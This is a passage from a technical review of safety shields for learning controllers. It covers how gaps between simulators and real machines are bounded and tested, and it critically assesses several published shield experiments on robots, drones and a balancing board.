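The experiments tested the shields in two versions each of three small environments: a data buffer for media streaming, a grid with bombs, and the game Pacman. The method drew between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Comparison shields, built from the observed frequencies without intervals, often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required safety level when samples were few or moderate in number.

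The robust shields met the safety requirement wherever the method could build them, but with too few samples it sometimes could not. In a version of Pacman where the player's moves can slip, the intervals were at first so wide that no policy met the requirement in the worst case. As samples increased, the rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities.

The measured safety levels are rough estimates, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, repeated for three random seeds. A policy that is safe in 90 per cent of episodes would get through 15 without a failure about one time in five. The case for the robust shields therefore depends mainly on the proof, although the simpler shields clearly failed in the tests.

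The method also does not transfer directly to the ball. It requires a finite model in which all states that share an abstract state have the same transition probabilities. The ball's grid doesn't meet this requirement, because states at the four corners of a single cell can end up in four different cells.

The proof covers the system that produced the samples. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues allow the samples to come from earlier runs of the real system or from a simulator, and their experiments used a simulator of the same environment in which the agent then acted. If the samples come from a simulator and the shield is then used on a plant, the guarantee covers only the simulator.

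More simulator samples can make a shield less safe. In the Pacman simulator, the ghost deliberately moves towards the player with probability 0.4. Suppose the probability is 0.5 in the game where the shield is used. With 100 simulator samples, a 99 per cent interval would run from about 0.28 to 0.53 and include the true value. With 20,000, it would run from 0.39 to 0.41 and exclude it. The shield would then permit more actions, based on a more precise estimate of the wrong probability. To cover the real game, the designer would have to widen every interval by the largest possible difference between the simulator and that game, which cannot be estimated from simulator samples alone.

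## How can the difference be measured on the real plant?

The margin for an inflated shield has to come from trials on the plant. In each trial, the tester brings the plant to some state, applies one action for one control period and records the resulting state. The tester then simulates the same action from the same state and records the one-step gap between the two results.

Sensor error makes the comparison less accurate, because the tester has to measure both the starting state and the result. For a ball in free fall, the measured difference between the simulated and real heights can be wrong by about twice the error of a single reading. Deciding how many trials are enough is harder, since nobody can test every state.

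### The largest gap in N trials

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) proposed an early method in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification* and tested it on hardware. They run $N$ trials from random states with random commands and record the largest gap between the simulator and the real system. Apart from measurement error, this maximum cannot exceed the true worst case, and it is usually smaller. Their theorem limits how much it can miss.

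The argument is short. Take the gap size that only a fraction $p$ of all possible trials would exceed. The observed maximum falls short of it only if every one of the $N$ trials does. As in the calculation for Uppaal's intervals, the probability of this is $(1-p)^N$. With confidence

$$1-(1-p)^N,$$

the largest observed gap therefore covers all but a fraction $p$ of further trials drawn in the same way. The formula is the same for every plant and simulator, however many state variables there are.

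The first test used the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech with small wheeled robots that outside researchers can control remotely. The model was a "unicycle", which has only a position and a heading and follows speed and turning commands exactly. In each trial, Akella and colleagues sent a robot to within 0.1 metres of a random point and then gave it a random command. The largest gap in 600 trials was 0.198. The formula gives 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.5 per cent of further trials will have a gap no larger than this. They collected 2,400 observations in all, and at least 99.5 per cent of the gaps were below 0.198.

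The second robot walked on four legs. The unicycle model doesn't represent leg joints, so the comparison used only the robot's position and heading. A separate walking controller turned the model's commands into leg movements. With 100 trials, the coverage was 97 per cent at the same confidence.

Akella and colleagues then added the measured gap to the model as a random disturbance and adjusted their controllers in simulation until at least 99 per cent of runs were safe, again with 95 per cent confidence. The robots had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Without any tuning on hardware, the wheeled robots succeeded in all 40 test runs and the walking robot in all 10. Because these samples are small, the same formula supports only a success rate of at least 93 per cent for the wheeled robots and 74 per cent for the walking robot.

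The gap of 0.198 is almost twice the largest move the model robot can make in one period of 0.033 seconds, when it can drive at most 0.0066 metres and turn at most 0.104 radians. The figure combines metres and radians, and heading may account for most of it. It would be useless to a shield as a margin in every state variable. The adversary in the safety game could push the robot almost 20 centimetres per period while the robot could drive less than 1 centimetre, so a collision would be unavoidable from any starting point.

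Akella and colleagues could still find working controllers because they drew each disturbance at random instead of assuming the worst case. Random disturbances in different directions partly cancel, but an error that always has the same direction, such as the pull of a badly aligned wheel, does not.

### From one period to a whole run

A coverage of 99.5 per cent applies to one control period, and the test runs lasted up to 200 periods. If the periods were independent, the chance of staying within the measured gap for a whole run would be

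$$0.995^{200} \approx 0.37.$$

For the walking robot's 97 per cent, it would be about 0.002. A larger gap than expected doesn't necessarily cause a collision, but a proof that assumes the expected gap doesn't cover the rest of the run.

For a 99 per cent probability of staying within the gap for 200 periods, the tester would need a $p$ of about 0.00005, which takes about 60,000 trials. The tester can instead count a whole run as one trial and record the largest gap in it. By the same formula, the largest gap in 300 runs then covers 99 per cent of further runs with 95 per cent confidence, and the periods within a run no longer have to be independent. The robot time is the same, since 300 runs of 200 periods are also 60,000 periods. For the bouncing ball, 300 runs of two minutes would take ten hours, which is quite feasible.

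Both versions describe only trials drawn the same way as the first ones. Suppose the Robotarium's 3.2-by-2-metre floor has a slippery patch 10 centimetres across. The patch covers about 0.12 per cent of the floor, and the chance that 600 random trials all miss it is about 48 per cent. The theorem would still hold, because such a small patch affects very few random trials. But if the best route to the goal crosses the patch, the controller will encounter it in every run.

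Whole runs with one agent measure the gap only in the states that agent visits. This is a problem for a shield because it has to work with any agent, and even the same agent may visit other states after further training.

### Bounds that vary with state and action

The state-dependent margin that Sangeerth and colleagues used for their pendulum is called a simulation-gap function. In their 2024 method, the designer chooses the form of the function, for example a polynomial, and an optimisation program computes coefficients that keep its highest value as low as the observed gaps permit. The method adds the margin for unsampled states to this function.

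Much of such a bound can come from the spacing of the samples. In their pendulum example, reducing the spacing parameter from 0.011 to 0.0022 lowered the highest velocity bound from 0.203 to 0.056, but required about 25 times as many starting states. The bound depended only modestly on the state. For a pendulum at rest, the printed velocity bound is 0.050 at an angle of 0 and 0.063 at 0.2 radians, the two ends of the permitted range. At −0.2 radians, which is outside that range but inside the region the function is meant to cover, the formula gives a negative number. An upper limit on a distance cannot be negative, so the printed coefficients probably contain an error.

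The designer may also choose an unsuitable form for the function, which makes the bound larger than necessary. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025), in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function*, replaced the polynomial with a neural network and limited how steeply its output can change. They tried it on a wheeled robot that can move in any direction. Their settings imply that the bound can reach about 0.3 in one position coordinate, which is as far as the model robot can travel in one period at full speed. Almost two thirds of this is the allowance for unsampled states and actions.

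Both methods assume that the same state and action always lead to the same next state. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) reports a test in which this assumption fails. A controller designed with the earlier gap function drove a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, in the simulator Gazebo. Gazebo adds random variation to the robot's behaviour, so runs from the same starting state differed. Of 1,000 such runs, 44 ended in a collision.

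For the new version, they repeated each simulated trial 1,000 times and bounded the distance between the model's next state and the average of the simulator's next states. A controller designed with this bound had no collisions in 1,000 runs. The collision probability from this starting state is therefore at most 0.53 per cent, with 99 per cent confidence, by the calculation used earlier for Uppaal's intervals.

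The paper also gives a formal guarantee of 95.95 per cent, but only for the average trajectory, which can be safe even when individual runs are not. If half the runs hit the left wall of a corridor and half hit the right wall, the average path goes down the middle. Sangeerth and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and plan to work on guarantees for the true trajectory.

The figure of 95.95 per cent also has problems. It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, under which an average of $N$ samples with variance $M$ misses the true mean by more than $\delta$ with probability at most $M/(\delta^2N)$. With the printed values for the two position coordinates ($M = 0.007$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $N = 1{,}000$), the same steps give a guarantee of about 57 per cent. A $\delta$ of 0.05 would reproduce the printed error probabilities for position, so the printed $\delta$ may be a misprint. More seriously,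 the proof applies the inequality to one state and action at a time, but the result needs the estimates for all states and actions to be right at once. The robot has 441 possible actions, and the printed error probabilities for one coordinate, summed over those actions at a single state, already exceed 1.

These three papers compare a simple mathematical model with a more detailed simulator, Gazebo or PyBullet, and assume that the simulator is close to reality. None of them measures the gap to a real machine, and the 2026 paper leaves measurements on real systems to future work. A shield built from Gazebo would need a comparison between Gazebo and the robot.

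Repeating this procedure on a real TurtleBot would be hard. The paper's spacing, taken literally, requires about 13 million starting states. With 441 actions per state and 1,000 repetitions of each, that is almost six trillion trials of 0.01 seconds, or nearly 1,900 years of driving. If the gap is the same everywhere on the floor, the tester only has to vary the heading, and about 320 headings are enough. The driving time then falls to 16 days, not counting the time to return the robot to the start. The data collection reported in the paper took 8.7 hours, so it presumably used a shortcut of this kind.

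### Three kinds of conformance

The methods so far describe the difference as a distance. Another approach is to ask whether the model, with its uncertainty included, can do everything that the plant does. A relation of this kind is called conformance, and it allows certain properties proved for the model to carry over to the plant. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, distinguish three versions, from weakest to strictest:

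- **Reachset conformance:** at each time step, the set of outputs that the model can produce contains every output that the plant can produce.
- **Trace conformance:** the model can reproduce every complete sequence of the plant's outputs.
- **Simulation conformance:** the model can reproduce every sequence of the plant's states together with its outputs. The name has nothing to do with simulators. In this field, one system "simulates" another if it can match it step by step.

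A basketball rising at 10 m/s, with only its height measured, illustrates the differences. Because of drag, the ball is 1.1 centimetres lower than the free-fall model predicts after one control period and 3.9 centimetres lower after two. It is also 0.20 m/s slower than predicted after the first period. The table shows how three versions of the free-fall model handle this flight.

| Uncertainty added to free fall | Reachset | Trace | Simulation |
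|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed unknown offset in the height reading, up to 5 cm | yes | no | no |
| Offset of up to 5 cm that can change with each reading | yes | yes | no |
| Disturbance in each period of up to 2 cm in height and 0.25 m/s in velocity | yes | yes | yes |

In the first version, both deviations are within 5 centimetres, but no single offset explains both 1.1 and 3.9. The second version allows a new offset for each reading, so it matches the heights, but its velocity is still that of a ball without drag. Only the third version includes the real ball's velocity.

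A shield that looks up permitted actions by state needs simulation conformance. The ball's shield looks them up by height and velocity, and a speed error of 0.20 m/s shifts the lookup by ten cells. The second model would pass any check on the height readings but still give the shield the wrong velocity cells. An inflated simulator with a valid margin satisfies this strict relation because its predicted set contains each next state of the plant.

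Reachset conformance, one of the weaker relations, is enough to check whether a car following a planned sequence of commands can reach an obstacle. It also works when sensors cannot determine the full state. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) points out that simulation relations require an observable state, while reachset conformance allows simpler models and smaller uncertainties.

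### Fitting the uncertainty to measurements

The 2026 paper by Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff introduces ConfID, a method that fits the uncertainty of a given model for any of the three relations. The user supplies the model's equations and a list of places where errors may enter, such as a force, a torque or a sensor reading. ConfID leaves the equations unchanged and calculates how large each error must be allowed to be.

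For simulation conformance, it splits every recorded run into single steps, each of which starts from a measured state, as the shield's predictions do. Let $r_k$ be the difference between the measured next state and the predicted one, and let the columns of $G_k$ give the effect of one unit of each error source. In simplified form, the problem is

$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\ \gamma^\top\alpha \quad\text{such that for every step } k \text{ some } \beta_k \text{ satisfies}\quad r_k = G_k\beta_k,\quad |\beta_k| \le \alpha.$$

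Here $\alpha$ contains the permitted size of each error source, and $\beta_k$ is an explanation of step $k$ within those limits. The weights $\gamma$ reflect how much each source enlarges the predicted sets. The objective and constraints are linear, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with thousands of steps.

With one state variable and one error source, the solution is the largest observed gap, as in the Robotarium test. With more variables, the fitted set depends on which error sources the user supplies. The basketball's two recorded steps deviate by 1.1 and 0.8 cm in height and by 0.20 and 0.16 m/s in velocity. If the user supplies separate errors in height and velocity, the fitted set is a box that allows every combination of the two.

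A user who suspects a missing force could instead model the difference as an error in acceleration, which affects height and velocity together. An acceleration error of about 2 m/s² explains both steps to within half a millimetre of height. If that half millimetre is included as a second source of error, the fitted set is a narrow sloping strip with about a twentieth of the box's area, so a shield would have far fewer successor cells to consider.

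The set is symmetric, so it also allows an acceleration of 2 m/s² in the other direction, which drag never causes in a rising ball. The 2024 framework by Lützow and Althoff can also shift the centre of the uncertainty, which helps with one-sided errors like this.

In nonlinear models, the effect of an error is not exactly proportional to its size. ConfID therefore uses a linear approximation and adds extra uncertainty to cover the approximation error. In tests with a simulated quadrotor, leaving out this extra uncertainty reduced coverage under simulation conformance from about 90 to 70 per cent as the disturbances grew.

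### What the fitted model promises about new runs

The linear program guarantees that the model conforms to the recorded runs. For runs that nobody has recorded yet, ConfID gives a probability. If the user fits $d$ error sizes to $n$ independent runs, the model covers a new run from the same distribution with an average probability of at least

$$1-\frac{d}{n+1}.$$

A second bound adds a confidence level, and for $d = 1$ it reduces to the formula from the Robotarium test. In Lützow and colleagues' example, five error sizes and 500 runs guarantee 95 per cent coverage with a confidence above 99.9999 per cent. Each additional error source requires more data, so it is better to choose a few good ones. Under these bounds, a run counts as covered only if the model explains every step, so the coverage does not have to be multiplied over 200 periods.

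The first test used a simulated pendulum 5 per cent longer than the one in the model. The table shows the average share of unseen runs that the fitted models covered, with 200 runs for fitting and 50 repetitions.

| Model fitted for | Covered as reachset | Covered as trace | Covered as simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Trace conformance | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| Simulation conformance | 100% | 100% | 99% |

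The choice of relation therefore matters, because a model that predicted the range of angles very well reproduced none of the complete runs. But a stricter relation can make predictions less precise. For the quadrotor, the predicted output sets were 1.67 times as wide with simulation conformance as with reachset conformance.

The real data came from a KUKA KR300, a large industrial robot arm with six joints. The model combined the usual equations for rigid bodies with a friction law that Lützow and colleagues had fitted to two recorded movements. From the other 34 movements, they drew random windows of five steps, each 0.1 seconds long. Giving every state variable and sensor its own error source would have required at least 24 error sizes, which with 200 windows guarantees only 88 per cent coverage on average. Grouping some sources reduced the number to 13 for simulation conformance and raised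 the guarantee to about 94 per cent. Average coverage on unseen windows reached the guaranteed values to within about one percentage point.

This is good evidence that the method works on measurements from a real machine, within a fairly narrow setting. The unseen windows came from the same 34 movements as the windows used for fitting, so the result provides little evidence about new kinds of movement. The researchers also smoothed the recorded angles, velocities and torques, and their guarantees apply to the smoothed signals. Deviations would be larger for a shield that reads the raw sensors. Each window covers half a second, so the 94 per cent figure would have to be established again for longer runs.

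Friction also caused difficulty because it changes steeply when a joint is almost at rest. In the models fitted for simulation conformance, the bound on the approximation error grew without limit over several steps. A shield would not have this problem because it predicts only one period ahead.

### A brake on a test bench

Conformance tests on hardware can also work with very few runs, but then the guarantee is weak. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recorded eight braking manoeuvres on a test bench for car brakes. The temperature and the condition of the brake surface varied, and one test used a disk that had corroded for several days. They fitted a reachset-conformant model to six of the runs, and its predictions also enclosed the pressure and torque in the other two.

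The model has six error sizes and the fit used six runs, so the formula guarantees an average coverage of $1 - 6/7$, or about 14 per cent. Guaranteeing an average of 95 per cent would take 119 runs. Lützow and colleagues write that useful guarantees would need considerably more tests and different brake commands, since all eight runs used the same command. Varying the commands matters more for a shield, because it has to compare the effects of different actions.

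They also prove that a designer can measure a machine in parts. If each part has a reachset-conformant model and the models are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, the combined model also conforms. They tried this by fitting one model to the brake's hydraulics and another to its friction, then joining them. The combined model enclosed the measured torque, but it predicted a wider range of torques than a model fitted to the whole brake.

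Testing the parts separately could save a lot of testing on large machines, where full-scale trials are slow or dangerous. However, the probability bound holds for the whole machine only if each part was tested under the conditions it will meet inside the machine. A motor measured on a bench without a load may behave differently once it has to lift an arm. The result also covers reachset conformance, so a shield that needs simulation conformance cannot use it directly.

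### What a finite number of tests can refute

A single trial can show that a margin is too small. If the claimed margin is 0.02 and the trial has a gap of 0.03, the claim is false, as long as sensor error cannot explain the difference. It does not matter how the tester chose the trial. A tester who wants to refute a margin should therefore look where the simulator is likely to be wrong, such as at high speeds, near contacts or just after a change of command, instead of sampling at random. The probability bounds do not apply to such a search, but it may find the slippery patch that 600 random trials have a 50% chance of missing.

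A failed trial also shows where the model is wrong, so the designer can enlarge the predicted sets for those states and actions and solve the game again. It doesn't show that the shield is unsafe, because the unexpected successor may still be a safe cell.

No number of successful trials can prove that a margin holds everywhere. Lützow and Althoff write that testers can check conformance for the samples they have, but that conformance can "not be proven in general". The 2026 work on ConfID likewise claims exact conformance only for the recorded data.

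To extend the measurements from sampled states to all states, the designer has to assume a limit on how fast the gap can change from state to state, as in the simulation-gap functions. Testing can refute this assumption too, but cannot confirm it. Someone who tests the ball only at heights above 1 metre and speeds below 5 m/s will never record a bounce, and will conclude that the gap changes slowly everywhere.

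Results also stop being valid when the plant changes. After the eight braking manoeuvres, the test-bench team doubled one setting of the pressure controller and recorded one new run of 1.5 seconds. Between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed and left the predicted set, which refuted the old model for the modified brake. The team enlarged the uncertainty until the predicted set contained the new run too, but one run is far too little data for a useful guarantee about the next run.

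## What happens when shields are tested outside the simulator they came from?

The brake experiment compared a model with a machine but did not include a shield. The equivalent test for a shield is to run it on a system other than the one it was built from and count the accidents. Few research groups have done this, and many published tests could not have exposed a model error.

### Tests inside the same model

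Brorholt and colleagues (2023) write that a finished strategy can be applied in the real world or evaluated by statistical model checking. They report only the evaluation, even for the voltage converter and the oil pump.

A hardware test of the converter would need very little running time. The paper gives the converter's costs per 120 microseconds. If the safety test used episodes of the same length, its million episodes would add up to two minutes of operation. Building a controller that can look up the shield's output many times within 120 microseconds would be the hard part.

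*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) presents software that computes a shield and attaches it to common reinforcement-learning programs. It comes with MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid games with hazards such as slippery tiles next to lava or an opponent on patrol. The software generates the shield's model from the game's definition, so the model and the game are "aligned by construction".

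This removes a common source of mistakes, but it also means no test in these games can contain a model error, apart from a bug in the translation. In the lava game, the agent slips with the same probability in the shield's model as in the game. Shields that limited the risk of each action to 1 or 0.1 per cent allowed only a few falls into the lava, while an agent without a shield kept falling in throughout training. The opponent is a partial exception, because it follows a fixed route in the game but the shield's model treats its moves as an adversary's choices. This only makes the shield more cautious, since the model includes the real route along with worse ones.

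For other environments, the user has to supply the model and a function that assigns each observation to a state of the model. On a real machine, either could be wrong.

*Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents to choose the movements, radio channels and transmission power of a group of drones. If a movement would bring two drones too close together, a shield makes the drone hover instead. In simulation, the shielded agents met the reliability requirement for safety messages sooner than unshielded ones and sent about 55 megabits of data per second, compared with 48. But the movement model leaves out wind, drag and braking distance. Each movement shifts a drone by exactly 1 metre, and a drone that has to hover stops at once.

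### When only the agent is out of date

In a shielded system, the agent has learned what usually follows its actions, and the shield has a model of what can follow them. When a test changes the conditions, either one can become wrong while the other remains right.

Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025), in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, report that their approach is "robust to distribution shifts, e.g., between simulation and reality". In Dyna-Q, the agent learns from both real steps and steps replayed from a model it has learned. Jin and colleagues trained agents in gridworlds of 6 by 6 or 7 by 7 cells, then placed obstacles across the agent's usual path in one world and kept a gate closed until the third time step in the other.

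Without a shield, the agent ran into the obstacles and the gate. A simple shield that replaced each unsafe action with a stop prevented the collisions, but in the first world the agent then stood still forever. The new shield simulates a few steps ahead, including its own interventions, to choose a better safe action. With a prediction horizon of 0, the agent was still looping after 30 steps, but with a horizon of 1 it found a new route to the goal. In the world with the gate, it arrived in 9 steps, compared with 13 for an agent retrained there.

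These are real gains in performance after a change, but the shield's safety was never in doubt, because its safety model contains exactly the transitions possible in the environment. The simple shield had no collisions either. If the shield's own map had lacked the new obstacles, both shields would have let the agent drive into them. The experiment therefore shows robustness to errors in what the agent has learned in two small grids, but it does not test errors in the shield's model.

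Jin and colleagues also explain that moving obstacles would be harder because a hard guarantee would require the model to include every cell an obstacle might reach. An obstacle that can move one cell per step may be in any of 25 cells by the third step, which is more than half of either grid. Inflation has the same drawback for the ball.

### A wrong model of braking

A stricter test gives the shield itself a wrong model. *Event-Driven Safe Control of a Black-Box Balancing Wheel with Friction-Gated Actuation* (Harwani, Navarkar and colleagues, 2026) does this in simulation for a one-wheeled electric board. The board balances using a built-in controller that outsiders cannot inspect. A rider steers it by leaning and twisting the hips, so the team added a sliding weight to imitate the leaning and a motor-driven flywheel to imitate the twisting.

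The supervisor does more than a shield because it chooses when to turn and when to drive, but its braking rule works like a shield. While the board is driving, the supervisor predicts the path the board would take if it braked now. The supervisor brakes if that path would enter a 0.6-metre circle around a person or leave the 5 by 4 metre arena.

The prediction comes from a simple equation for the speed $v$ when the weight is $\delta$ units forward of its neutral position:

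$$T\dot v = k\,\delta - v.$$

With the weight held at position $\delta$, the speed settles at $k\delta$. Harwani and colleagues measured $k$ as 17.7 millimetres per second per unit, at one position of the weight, and assumed a lag $T$ of 0.8 seconds. At the usual driving position of 20 units, the board reaches 0.354 m/s, and the equation gives a stopping distance of 0.53 metres.

They compared two main designs. One uses the average values of the fitted models. The other, robust design uses the longest stopping distance for any $k$ within 20 per cent and any $T$ within 30 per cent of these values, which is 0.63 metres at the same speed. It also adds a margin for heading drift and updates its estimate of the floor's friction after each attempt to turn. They prove that if $k$ and $T$ stay within the assumed ranges, the heading drift at any given point of a braking path has at most about a 4.6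 per cent chance of exceeding its margin.

The first test used 500 simulated boards with properties drawn from the fitted models. The mismatch tests ran each design 300 times per scenario on boards that broke the assumptions. A violation means the board entered the person's circle or left the arena.

| Simulated board | Violations, average design | Violations, robust design |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn from the fitted models | 7.2% | 1.8% |
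| Lag, gain or heading drift outside the assumed range | 20.7–37.0% | 6.0–12.3% |
| Speed keeps rising while the weight is forward | at least 99% | at least 99% |

In the last row, the speed keeps changing for as long as the weight is away from neutral, instead of settling. For example, if the constants stay the same and only the last term disappears, the equation becomes $T\dot v = k\delta$. Moving the weight back to neutral then no longer stops the board, as it did under the original equation. The board keeps whatever speed it has, and the weight has to go behind neutral to slow it down.

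The weight moves at only 11.5 units per second, so it takes 1.7 seconds to return to neutral from 20 units. During that time the board speeds up from 0.354 to about 0.74 m/s. It stops after about 2.3 metres, more than four times the predicted distance. No values of $k$ and $T$ within the assumed ranges produce this behaviour, so the robust design failed as badly as the other one, in at least 297 of 300 runs.

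Other differences in the board's behaviour did far less harm. When each turn was half as large as expected, or much more variable, the robust design had violations in at most 1.3 per cent of runs. Its braking rule does not use the model of turning, so a board that turned badly just took longer. On a floor with much higher friction, the robust design had no violations. In 94.6 per cent of those runs, it inferred that the board could not turn and stopped it safely. Safety therefore depends on whether the braking rule relies on the part of the model that is wrong.

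Harwani and colleagues used the real board only to collect measurements for the models, and never ran the supervisor on it. The evidence for the turning model is thin, because only 19 of 24 trials were usable and the board turned in just 4 of them. They call the response to the weight "the most safety-critical open item". They measured a steady speed at one position, which suggests that the speed settles on the real board, but they list both the lag and the type of response as assumptions.

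### Tests on real robots

In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) tested a shield on a Stretch 2, a wheeled indoor robot. Their method, FEARL, splits the controller into a large model that interprets the task and a small neural network that combines the large model's output with distance readings to choose an action. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 11 directions across the front of the robot. The safety rules refer only to these readings. For example, the robot must not drive forward if the middle readings are 0.2 metres or less.

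Before the robot drove, a verification program searched for the combinations of inputs for which the small network obeys the rules without the shield. It certified 77.1 per cent of the input range, and the shield checks actions only in the rest. The certificate is statistical, giving 97.6 per cent confidence that the network breaks a rule in at most 0.5 per cent of the certified range.

The test took place in an area of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. With the shield, the robot had no collisions in 18 episodes. Without it, the robot collided in 27.8 per cent of episodes, or 5 out of 18. It reached its goal in 61.1 per cent of episodes both with and without the shield.

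Corsi and colleagues write that the safety mechanism "remains fully effective" on the real robot. Eighteen episodes cannot establish that much. By the same calculation as for the simulated shields, the highest collision rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/18} \approx 0.15.$$

The comparison with the unshielded robot is more convincing. If the shield had made no difference, the chance of all five collisions happening in unshielded episodes would be about 2 per cent. The shield therefore very probably prevented collisions, but the shielded robot's collision rate could still be between zero and about one in seven episodes.

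The learned controller relied on the shield. Similar controllers without a shield had collided in only 1.3 and 2.7 per cent of simulated episodes. Those controllers received an overhead picture of the room, which the real robot did not, so some of the increase to 27.8 per cent may be because the real robot's task was harder.

In a second hardware test, *CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put a shield between a Franka Research 3 robot arm and a large pretrained model that proposes short sequences of movements. The shield turns depth images into a cloud of obstacle points and predicts the path of the gripper and anything it is carrying. It releases only the movements before the first one that would come too close to an obstacle. If the first movement in the sequence would come too close, the arm retreats a little and the shield checks the scene again.

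The model had learned to move a carrot on a table with no obstacles. When the team put an obstacle in the way, the arm completed none of 20 episodes without touching it. With the shield, it completed all 20. The 95 per cent upper limit for the shielded arm's failure rate is still about 14 per cent, but the difference is too large to be chance.

The shield did worse in a larger simulated test with more varied tasks and obstacles. For a pretrained model with extra safety training, it reduced the share of episodes with a safety violation from 52.6 to 6.1 per cent over 900 episodes. For three other models, between 17 and 26 per cent of episodes still had a violation, so the perfect score on the real arm probably reflects an easier test. In simulation, the shield barely raised the share of tasks that the safety-trained model completed without a violation, from 25.3 to 25.6 per cent. In most of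 the episodes that the shield made safe, the model did not complete the task.

### How the published tests compare

The table also includes the driving shields by Cano Córdoba and colleagues, which handled delay and ran in the simulator CARLA.

| Shield | Basis for judging an action | Tested on | Gap between model and plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brorholt and colleagues (2023) | Simulated runs | The same equations | Left out |
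| Pranger and Könighofer | Model generated from the game | The same game | Left out, since none can arise |
| Jin and colleagues | Safety model assumed to be exact | Changed gridworlds | Tested for the agent, left out for the shield |
| Peng and colleagues | Distances that drones report to each other | Simulated drones | Left out |
| Cano Córdoba and colleagues | Simplified driving model | CARLA | Tested in a second simulator |
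| Harwani and colleagues | Stopping distances from a partly assumed model | Simulated boards, some deliberately different | Ranges assumed, then tested in simulation |
| Corsi and colleagues | Measured distances | Real robot, 18 episodes | Tested, not bounded |
| Wang and colleagues | Measured distances and a short motion forecast | Real arm, 20 episodes | Tested, not bounded |

None of these groups measured a bound on the gap, built a shield with that bound and then ran the shield on hardware. The Robotarium and quadruped trials come closest, but they used a measured disturbance with controllers rather than with a shield.

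The two shields with hardware tests depend least on a simulator of the dynamics. FEARL's rules contain no equation of motion. CarryOn's shield has one, but it looks ahead over only a few movements and starts again from fresh images. The shields of Brorholt, Cano Córdoba, Harwani and their colleagues all depend on predicted dynamics, and none has run on a physical machine. The encouraging results from real robots are therefore mostly evidence for distance sensing, and provide little evidence about how a shield built from simulated runs would perform on a plant.

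### Does live measurement close the gap?

Peng and colleagues present their shield as a remedy for the gap between simulation and reality. They concede that their simulator doesn't model drag or sudden radio interference, so an agent trained in it may choose unsafe actions. The shield checks each action against live data, including the distances between drones, before the drone carries it out. If the shield predicts a violation, the drone hovers and stops transmitting. In their view, this keeps the drones safe without further training.

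The opposite view is that the gap between the simulator and the real plant affects a shield too, because the shield has to use a model to predict what an action will do. Könighofer and colleagues take this position when they describe a shield's guarantees as relative to the world model.

The two views are partly about different errors. A shield with correct predictions can make up for an agent that learned from a poor simulator, as happened in the changed gridworlds. Live measurement also corrects the shield's estimate of the present state, but not its predictions of what happens next.

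How much this matters depends on how far ahead the shield has to predict. Suppose a drone flies towards an obstacle at speed $v$, reacts after a delay $\tau$ and then brakes with a deceleration $b$. The distance it needs is

$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

The drone can measure its speed and its distance from the obstacle, but not how well it will brake. At 10 m/s, with a delay of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², it needs 11 metres to stop. If a heavy load or a tailwind lowers the deceleration to 4 m/s², it needs 13.5 metres, so a shield that intervenes at 12 metres acts too late. At 1 m/s, the same drop in deceleration adds only 2.5 centimetres. Slow machines with good brakes can therefore rely on measurement far more than fast ones.

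The real robots were in this favourable position. FEARL averages its laser readings over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans per second, so the averaged readings lag by 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. At 0.25 m/s, the top speed of the simulated robot, a robot travels 2.5 to 5 centimetres in that time, out of a 20-centimetre margin. At 1 m/s, the lag alone would use up half to all of the margin.

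CarryOn's forecast is similarly short. It treats the arm as a damped spring that follows its target, where $\omega$ sets how quickly it responds. In this model, an arm moving at speed $v$ when commanded to hold its position overshoots by $v/(e\omega)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. At 0.3 m/s, that is 1.1 centimetres for $\omega = 10$ per second and 2.2 centimetres for $\omega = 5$. So if the arm responds half as fast as assumed, it overshoots by about one more centimetre, which a modest margin can cover. Moving obstacles are a bigger problem, because processing the images takes 171 milliseconds on average, and a hand moving at 0.5 m/s travels 8.5 centimetres in that time.

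Sensors also introduce assumptions. If FEARL's scanner gets no valid reading in one of its directions, the software fills in the maximum distance of 3 metres, so a surface that reflects the laser away from the scanner could count as open space. The 11 directions are 18 degrees apart, so an object 5 centimetres wide can fall between two of them at a distance of 0.2 metres. Both problems are unrelated to the robot's dynamics, and either could let the robot drive into something while obeying every rule.

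Live measurement does not always make up for a wrong model. The balancing board's simulated supervisor received the board's position throughout the run, but it still failed almost every time when the brakes worked differently from its model. The bouncing ball is a harder case because it has no equivalent of hovering or braking, and perfect readings of its height and velocity do not correct a wrong bounce factor.

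Measurement can make up for errors in a shield's forecast when sensors detect the danger directly and the machine has a fallback that is quick and predictable enough for the safety margin. Otherwise the shield is only as reliable as its forecast. The drones of Peng and colleagues might meet these conditions at low speed, but their simulation cannot test this because its drones stop instantly.

### What regulators ask of a simulator

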